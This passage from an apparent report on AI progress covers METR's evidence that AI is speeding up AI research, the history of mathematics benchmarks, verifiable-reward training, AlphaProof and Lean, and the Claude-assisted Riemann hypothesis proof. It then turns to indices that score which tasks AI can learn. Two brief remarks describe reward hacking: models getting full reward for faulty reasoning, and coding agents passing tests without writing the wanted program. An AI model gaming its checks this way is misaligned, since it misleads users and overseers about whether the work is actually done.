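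METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less defined work may not have sped up as much.

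Progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and even the fourfold figure is likely to be too high, according to the paper.

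The paper predicts that the gain per point will grow as models become more useful to researchers. Its calculation also assumes that a better algorithm is equivalent to the same increase in compute at any scale. If the improvements AI finds are like the transformer, much of their value will appear only when someone trains a larger model with them.

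## Mathematics: answers a machine can check

Much of METR's evidence for faster progress concerns tasks with clear answers, and few subjects have clearer answers than mathematics. A program can compare a number with the correct one or check a formal proof line by line. In 2021, language models failed nearly all the school competition problems researchers gave them. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

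| Date | Test | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MATH (school competitions) | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | MATH | 69.6% |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points |
| December 2024 | MATH | 90.0% |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (research-level problems) | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath | 94% |
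| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | proved |

### Doubts about scale

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Each has a single final answer in a fixed format, so a program can mark it. The best model tested, a version of GPT-2, got 6.9% right. Six university students each tried 20 problems in an hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist solved 18. That puts the human range at roughly 40 to 90%, although 20 problems is a small sample and a true beginner would score lower.

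Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models would be enough and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger had raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%, about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10³⁵ parameters.

Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, reached 50.3% only 15 months later. Its size explains little of the gain. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Minerva scored only 7 points more than a version with 62 billion parameters. By that measure, growing from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 540 billion would add fewer than four points.

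Other changes contributed more. Google trained Minerva further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem then raised its score from about 34% to 50%. Mathematical text had already helped in 2021, when a GPT-2 model trained on about five million exercises did as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not been trained on them. But writing out the reasoning first lowered scores that year, so it seems to have become useful only once models could write mostly correct steps.

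Models passed the weakest of the six students in mid-2022 and matched the medallist by late 2024, so crossing this range took about two and a half years.

### How far short the forecasts fell

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score on it in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, about a quarter of the actual result. Steinhardt had thought the forecasts too optimistic because they predicted more than 50% by 2025. Samotsvety, a separate group with a strong forecasting record, gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

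Some later forecasts were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt's prediction for June 2023 was slightly too high. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score, 40%, was almost exactly right.

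The next year's progress again surprised nearly everyone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecast for a proof on a public forecasting site was still 2035 just before the hypothesis was proved, though many participants there rarely update their predictions.

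### Training on checked answers

Much of the progress since 2024 came from reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them with a verifiable reward:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, say 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
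3. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model tries more problems, and the cycle repeats.

In a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed, the size of the adjustment for each attempt depends on

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m the average reward of the group and s the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so A is 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If only one succeeds, its A is 3.9. Rare successes therefore have the most influence.

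If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance. Pretraining matters partly because it makes the first successes frequent enough to learn from.

OpenAI had used a simple form of this method by 2023. It had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to MATH's training problems, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them. OpenAI aimed only to teach a consistent format, but the model set the record of 69.6%. Steinhardt guessed that this training contributed about 8 points of the gain over Minerva, and that a larger, better-trained base model contributed about 6.

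OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, followed in September 2024. On that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the American Olympiad team, the company reported 12% for its ordinary model GPT-4o and 74% for o1 on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring program to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gain from 12% to 74% came from both training and more test-time compute, because o1 writes much longer answers. As in Hex, training and test-time compute can partly replace each other.

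DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It took a pretrained model and trained it further without worked examples of reasoning, using only rewards for output that a program could check. The model's score on the same exam rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek later reported that its reasoning training cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million spent on pretraining the underlying model. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments, but the relatively low cost of adding reasoning to an existing model helps explain how quickly other companies could follow.

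The advantage of reasoning models is largest on hard problems. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) compared o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On MATH, o1-mini scored 90.0% and Gemini 86.5%. On the hardest 197 problems in a new collection from American competitions, o1-mini scored 41.1% and Gemini 9.6%. The two models came from different companies and differed in more than reasoning, but the comparison shows that a nearly solved test can hide a large difference between models.

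Checking only the final answer has weaknesses. *Skywork-Math* (2024) notes that programs can differ in how they recognise complicated formulas, which changes some scores on MATH by up to 5%. A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still receive the full reward.

### AlphaProof: making its own practice

Proof checkers avoid this weakness by checking every step. In the most widely used one, Lean, a user states a theorem in a precise language and then proves it step by step. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, for example, the user starts by writing the odd number n as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. Squaring gives 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also one more than twice a whole number and therefore odd. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

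Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean in much the same way as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. Its training had to overcome a shortage of formal problems, because translating mathematics into Lean by hand is very slow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the solution:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems, from school mathematics to Olympiad level, into Lean. The resulting training set contained about 80 million formal problems.
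2. AlphaProof searched for a proof of each statement, or for a proof that it was false.
3. Lean checked the attempts, and AlphaProof learned from those that passed.
4. When it met a particularly hard new problem, AlphaProof generated many variants of it, practised on those and then returned to the original.

Errors in translation do little harm in the first step, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. At the 2024 Olympiad, however, AlphaProof had to solve the exact problems on the paper, so experts translated them by hand. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems.

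The training resembles self-play because the system produces its own examples and exact rules determine whether they are correct. The final step is especially similar, since the system creates new practice problems at roughly the difficulty it needs.

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay at a suitable level. Mathematics has no such opponent, so someone has to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and AlphaProof's ultimately came from problems that people had written. A game also always ends in a result, whereas a failed search for a proof may reveal very little. Lean can check that a statement is true but not whether it is worth proving, so a program that wrote its own problems at random could fill its training with correct but useless theorems.

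### Gold without a proof checker

Lean was probably not the decisive cause, because the best Olympiad result did not need it. Google DeepMind's general model, Gemini Deep Think, reached gold-medal standard in 2025 by working in ordinary language without a proof checker. It solved five of the six problems, and no AI system solved the sixth.

The result shows that skills learned through pretraining and reasoning training can carry over to written proofs that only people can fully judge. On exam problems, these skills were enough for a model to overtake a system built around Lean within a year. Verifiable rewards may still have been necessary, since a model can learn from checked answers and later work without a checker.

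General capability was also only part of the explanation. For a long time, Anthropic's Claude models were weaker in mathematics than their overall capability would predict. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that this gap had nearly closed by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### New ability or old ability made reliable

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning on checked answers adds to what a model learns in pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and further training raises this to 70 in 100. With 256 attempts, the original model would still have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once.

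A team at Tsinghua University made this kind of comparison in 2025. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. The team concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely and could reduce the variety of approaches. But a team at Nvidia trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

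Comparisons over many attempts can overstate the original model's ability when a program checks only the final answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. The Tsinghua team read some of the solutions to guard against this.

The distinction also matters less for long proofs. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10³⁰, so it would almost certainly fail in any realistic number of attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%. The model can then finish proofs that it could not finish in practice before, even though it may have learned no new kind of step.

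### Volunteers, prizes and company money

Lean came from Leonardo de Moura, not from the companies. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that he released it as open-source code in 2013. For several years after 2015, only one other person, the student Sebastian Ullrich, added code to it. Mathematicians then used it to build Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. In 2021, a donor gave $20 million to Carnegie Mellon University, and the Lean community began checking a difficult new proof for the mathematician Peter Scholze.

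A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how useful this library is and how much faster machines can now add to it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to write the proof in Lean since 2024, supported by a five-year grant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code.

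The agents built on Mathlib and on earlier work on a special case of the theorem. Anthropic also says that most of the code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. The agents translated the proof into code and filled in its details, work that had been a serious bottleneck for training and checking.

Prizes seem to have played a smaller part. The trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023, reserving $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A small team won the first progress prize in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems with an adapted open model from DeepSeek. The prize encouraged open work, but the systems that reached gold in 2025 were not public, so their developers must have had other reasons to build them. The $1 million prize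 offered for the Riemann hypothesis in 2000 also had no visible effect for most of the time since.

### The Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. It also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the next day. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel, written independently of Lean's, found no mistakes.

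A kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which people had read to make sure it was the usual one. Volunteers had therefore done an important part of the checking before the proof existed.

Checking also made an argument of this length possible. The code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If a careful author made a mistake in one of every 10,000, about 80 would be false, and any of them might ruin the proof. With Lean, Claude could build on each result without carrying such errors forward. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for people to referee in a reasonable time. OpenAI's solution to another famous prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, came out in September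 without formal validation, which Todd says could take several years.

Days later, on 25 November, a team at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a more manageable version of the proof. It had about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and six kernels accepted it. People need longer to understand the proof. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that no human had read all of the original code and that Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument.

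Pretraining probably gave the models very wide knowledge of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of it well. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected a proof of this weaker version of the hypothesis to need new concepts, but OpenAI's model proved it in October by finding hidden connections between known ones.

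Alpöge's expertise mattered too. In the account Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested a crucial part of the construction and moved ahead of Alpöge near the end. The final stretch ran from 6 October to 16 November. Torres says most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, so expert guidance is not always necessary.

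Test-time compute is the hardest contribution to measure. Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August failed, though Anthropic reports that it produced a new result on a related question. The attempt generated about 31 million tokens, and none of the 650 ideas in its first round worked. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that the November proof depended on far more computing power than an individual could buy. That is plausible, since Alpöge works for a company with enormous resources, but he has not disclosed how much computing power the proof used.

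## Scoring tasks to predict which will fall quickly

Mathematics has exact rules and answers that a machine can check, while driving has few exact rules, and its results take hundreds of millions of miles to confirm. If features like these determine how fast machines improve, researchers should be able to score a task on them before the progress happens. Economists and AI researchers have tried this several times since 2017, each time influenced by the training method that was most successful then.

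### Eight criteria from 2017

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight features that make a task suitable for machine learning:

1. It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as a photograph into the name of a dog breed.
2. Large digital collections of examples exist, or people can create them.
3. It has clear goals and gives clear feedback.
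4. It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on broad background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the machine decided.
6. Users can tolerate some errors and do not need a provably correct answer.
7. The task does not change quickly.
8. It takes no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The list mainly describes supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as AlexNet did from ImageNet. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell limited their claims to that approach. They treated Go and chess as exceptions to the fourth criterion, because a computer can simulate both games perfectly and so produce millions of labelled examples by itself.

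Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and the economist Daniel Rock then applied a slightly longer version of the criteria to the whole American economy. For *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), they had online workers rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The activities cover 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs.

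| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 3.90 | Massage therapists | 2.78 |
| Mechanical drafters | 3.90 | Animal scientists | 3.09 |
| Morticians and funeral directors | 3.89 | Archeologists | 3.11 |
| Credit authorizers | 3.78 | Public address announcers | 3.13 |
| Brokerage clerks | 3.78 | Plasterers | 3.14 |

Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore expected companies to redesign jobs more often than to automate them completely. The scores were almost unrelated to wages. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, so a small change in the raters' opinions could move an occupation in the middle of the ranking a long way.

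The fourth criterion has held up worst. Pretraining gave language models very broad background knowledge, and later models learned to write out long chains of reasoning. Graduate-level science questions and Olympiad problems need both, yet they were among the tasks on which machines improved fastest. The sixth criterion also looks wrong for mathematics, where requiring a provably correct answer helped because a proof checker can reject every faulty attempt. The criteria about clear feedback and physical skill have held up better.

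Brynjolfsson and colleagues had warned that the criteria covered only near-term opportunities and would need updating as methods changed. The list describes machine learning in 2017 reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for long forecasts because the largest surprises came from new methods.

### Wei's rule

In 2025 Jason Wei proposed a much simpler rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A new diet is the reverse, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing it takes years. According to the rule, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability has five parts:

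1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse. A simple right-or-wrong check can come close to this if a developer averages its results over many examples.

The reasoning is that a network learns most when it can make many adjustments and each one carries a strong signal, as in training on mathematics problems with known answers. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly argues that verifiability is the most predictive feature of a task. He asks how far an AI can practise the task, which requires being able to start again after a failure, make many attempts and receive a reward. Driving on public roads doesn't meet the first of these requirements,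 because a crash can't be undone.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models were unusually good at checking answers, relative to how well they could solve the problems, on Sudoku, on a logic puzzle called 3SAT and on two sets of mathematics problems. Having a model check the answers also improved results more on these tasks than on others.

The evidence for the rule itself is weaker. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, and without such tasks for comparison, we can't tell how much verifiability contributed to AI's successes.

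People can also make a task more verifiable, as Wei acknowledges. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code. Protein researchers created a reliable check by holding a blind contest, and volunteers spent years building the library that made it possible to check the Riemann proof. A task's verifiability depends partly on how much work people have already put into it. If they work hardest on problems that look ready to solve, their interest will account for some of the apparent effect of verifiability.

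The rule is also little help in predicting timing. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years", but gives no way to tell which will be solved first. In the 1950s, a computer could already determine who had won a chess game, yet chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. Wei could fairly reply that the rule concerns modern reinforcement learning, which did not work well on a wide range of tasks until recently. In that case, verifiability helps predict progress only once a suitable method and enough computing power exist.

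Even a fast and consistent check may measure the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* argues that every check on a programming agent is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and that training widens the difference between the two. An agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without writing the program the user wanted.

Hard-to-verify tasks also differ from one another. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader commented that tasks that are merely expensive to check will probably be automated much sooner than the others. Driving is one such task, because enough miles will show how safe a car is, but no amount of money will make everyone agree on which of two novels is better.

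### An index of what AI can practise

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses the same general idea to score nearly every task in O*NET. Its Reinforcement Learning Feasibility Index estimates how easily developers could build an environment where a language model could practise a task and receive a reward.

Each task first has to pass a physical gate. If it requires a body, for example to lift, walk or use fine hand movements, it scores zero. For the remaining tasks, a language model gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions:

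| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | rare experts judge the result, and disagree | a program can always check it |
| Simulation | practice needs real people or markets with something at stake | a digital copy costs almost nothing |
| Observability | vital information is unspoken or physical | all the information is in digital form |
| Variability | every case is unique | every case has the same structure |
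| Decision depth | dozens of decisions depend on one another | one input leads to one output |
| Feedback | signals are rare, late and general | signals follow every step and identify errors |
| Tool access | the work needs complicated on-screen software | software can do the work directly |
| Output | there is nothing concrete to inspect | there is a complete product to grade |

If S is the average of the eight scores, the index is

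(S − 1) / 9 × 100

so a task with all ones gets 0 and a task with all tens gets 100. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance.

The scoring model had to rate tasks for an AI that was already a capable pretrained model, and it could factor in methods likely to exist within five years. About 44% of tasks failed the physical gate, and those that passed had an average score of 52. The highest-scoring occupations were data entry keyers (76.1), proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners.

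Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three language models from different companies score the tasks, because earlier work had found that such ratings can vary greatly between models. The three rankings of occupations were almost the same, with correlations of 0.965 to 0.971. One model gave higher scores, averaging about 60 for tasks that passed the gate. The agreement shows that different models apply the instructions similarly, but models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes.

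The main comparison is with a 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues, which measures whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The two indices correlate at 0.91 across all occupations, but much of this comes from physical work, which scores low on both. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, and it is slightly negative when the 2024 ratings come from people instead of a language model.

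Air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators and railroad conductors score much higher on the new index than on the old one. Their work involves little text, but instruments give immediate feedback and the results are easy to verify. Chief executives and musicians score lower because their success is partly a matter of opinion and their working conditions are hard to simulate. Microbiologists also score lower, partly because laboratory work fails the physical gate.

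The high score for reactor operators points to a weakness in the scoring, which is that none of the eight dimensions directly measures how much harm a mistake would do. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell included tolerance for error in 2017. The history of self-driving cars suggests that low tolerance for error can add many years between a good demonstration and a usable system.

Weighting the dimensions equally is also questionable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call a simulated environment a prerequisite and say that training is impractical without one. Yet a task that scored 1 for simulation and 10 for everything else would have an index of 87.5, higher than any occupation's.

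### Which data a task generates

The index is meant to show where AI could learn, not when companies will use it. Building a practice environment costs about the same whether ten people or a million do the task, so companies have more reason to automate common work. *AI and Scale* (2026) applied this idea to computer vision and estimated that scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people.

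Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a theory of how such differences develop over time. In their model, carrying out a task also generates data about it, and the productivity of machines at the task is

f · D^η

where D is the data so far, η is a number between 0 and 1, and f differs between tasks. If η is 0.5, four times as much data doubles productivity. Machines then take over more of the work, which can generate still more data and widen their lead in the tasks they already do well. Data from one task can also help with similar ones. Tasks that machines cannot yet do at all have a "cold start" problem, and AI companies are hiring lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce the first examples.

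Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite this model for the view that verifiability is one of the main factors in how much useful data a task generates. Farboodi and colleagues, however, mention verifiability only as one possible reason for differences in f. They didn't measure f or η for actual tasks, so the model helps explain why some tasks might pull ahead but cannot predict which ones or when.

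### Scoring Go and driving

The eight dimensions can be tried out on two domains whose histories are known. The scores below are illustrative.

| Dimension | Go | Driving | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 10 | 6 | the rules decide who won, while safe driving takes many miles to confirm |
| Simulation | 10 | 4 | roads are easy to simulate, but other drivers are not |
| Observability | 10 | 5 | both Go players see the whole board, while a parked van can hide a child |
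| Variability | 9 | 2 | Go has one set of rules, while roads produce endless rare situations |
| Decision depth | 1 | 2 | both involve long series of connected decisions |
| Feedback | 2 | 4 | a Go game gives one result at the end, and a car gets frequent signals but few about serious danger |
| Tool access | 10 | 8 | software can place stones or steer a suitably equipped car |
| Output | 10 | 5 | a finished game is easy to score, while the record of a trip shows only part of how safe it was |
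| Average | 7.75 | 4.5 | |

For Go, the formula gives (7.75 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 75, about the same as for payroll clerks. For driving, it gives 39, well below the average for tasks that pass the gate. Under the index's actual rules, driving would probably fail the gate and score zero, as operators of agricultural equipment do. The index covers only language models trained in software, so a zero would not mean that cars can't learn to drive themselves.

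The ranking matches what happened, but anyone who scores past cases knows how they turned out. Someone scoring driving in late 2007, just after six vehicles had finished DARPA's city course, might have given it 9 for verification, because a car either finishes the course or doesn't, and 6 for variability. Those two changes would raise the index from 39 to 49, close to the average. Go's scores are just as easy to adjust. Its feedback score is low because each game has only one result, but someone who knows that AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search on every move might score it much higher.

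The example also shows how little the index helps predict timing. Chess would get nearly the same scores as Go, and neither game's rules have changed since the 1950s in ways that would affect those scores. Go's index would have been about 75 during the decades when Go programs lost to strong amateurs, and still about 75 in the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test has to fix the scores before anyone knows the outcome:

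1. Researchers choose a broad list of tasks, including many on which AI seems unlikely to improve soon.
2. They score every task and publish the scores.
3. They decide in advance how to measure progress, such as the share of attempts that independent experts accept.
4. After several years, they check whether the tasks with high scores improved most.
5. They compare the result with simpler predictions, for example that AI will improve most on the tasks where companies are spending the most money.

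The last step matters because even a correct score based on eight dimensions is of little use if investment predicts progress just as well.

None of the three proposals included such a test. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call a comparison with observed automation a natural next step. That comparison would be valuable, but it would not directly measure what AI can do, because companies' decisions to automate also depend on wages, laws and costs.

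The 2018 scores have the advantage of having been set before modern language models existed. Researchers could compare them with the success rates that Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues measured for language models on job tasks. The comparison would be incomplete, because that survey covered only text-based tasks suited to language models, which excludes many of the tasks that a good scoring system should rank lowest.

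### Open-ended work

If verifiability matters as much as Wei believes, AI should improve faster on tasks whose results can be clearly checked than on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is happening and describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

Part of their evidence comes from an experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two good but unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to measure the gap, but grading by researchers who have already studied the question is a much tougher test than most benchmarks.

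Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports similar results from METR. The length of the tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. But METR's staff did not find any of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The benchmark estimates were extrapolated from an index of general capability, which may explain part of the difference.

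These results are good evidence of a gap in late 2026, but weaker evidence that it is growing. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The survey by Mertens and colleagues showed that AI has also been improving at work that has no automatic check.

### Turning judgement into a checklist

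Developers are trying to narrow the gap with rubrics, which break a general judgement into separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a good rubric as one whose criteria are explicit, organised, independent and possible to check separately. A rubric for medical advice might ask whether the answer names the likely cause, mentions a dangerous alternative and says when to see a doctor. Training can then work much as it does in mathematics, except that a second model checks each answer against the criteria. If there are ten criteria, an answer that meets seven gets a reward of 0.7.

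This gives open-ended work something close to Wei's fifth property, a reward that ranks answers from better to worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that such checklists work better than reward models that give a single overall score. But they also cite a study in which fixed rubrics poorly approximated complicated goals.

Rubrics can also cover research. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), ten scientists supplied 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. These problems have no answer key, so the scientists specified which direction the research should take and what a good result must include. This makes the work possible to grade, but people have already decided what to investigate next, which is one of the hardest decisions in research.

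Disagreement among experts also limits how accurate a checker can be. If seven out of ten experts approve of an answer and three do not, a checker that always gives the same verdict on that answer can agree with at most seven of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no such checker can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people disagree about the right answer. A rubric can settle which opinion to reward, but the model then learns that opinion rather than an objective truth.

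Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink already told their scoring models to allow for rubrics when judging how verifiable a task is. A low score may therefore last only until someone writes a good rubric, at least for tasks where an expert can judge quality from the finished work. Rubrics help much less when the result takes years to appear, as with a new diet or a company's strategy.
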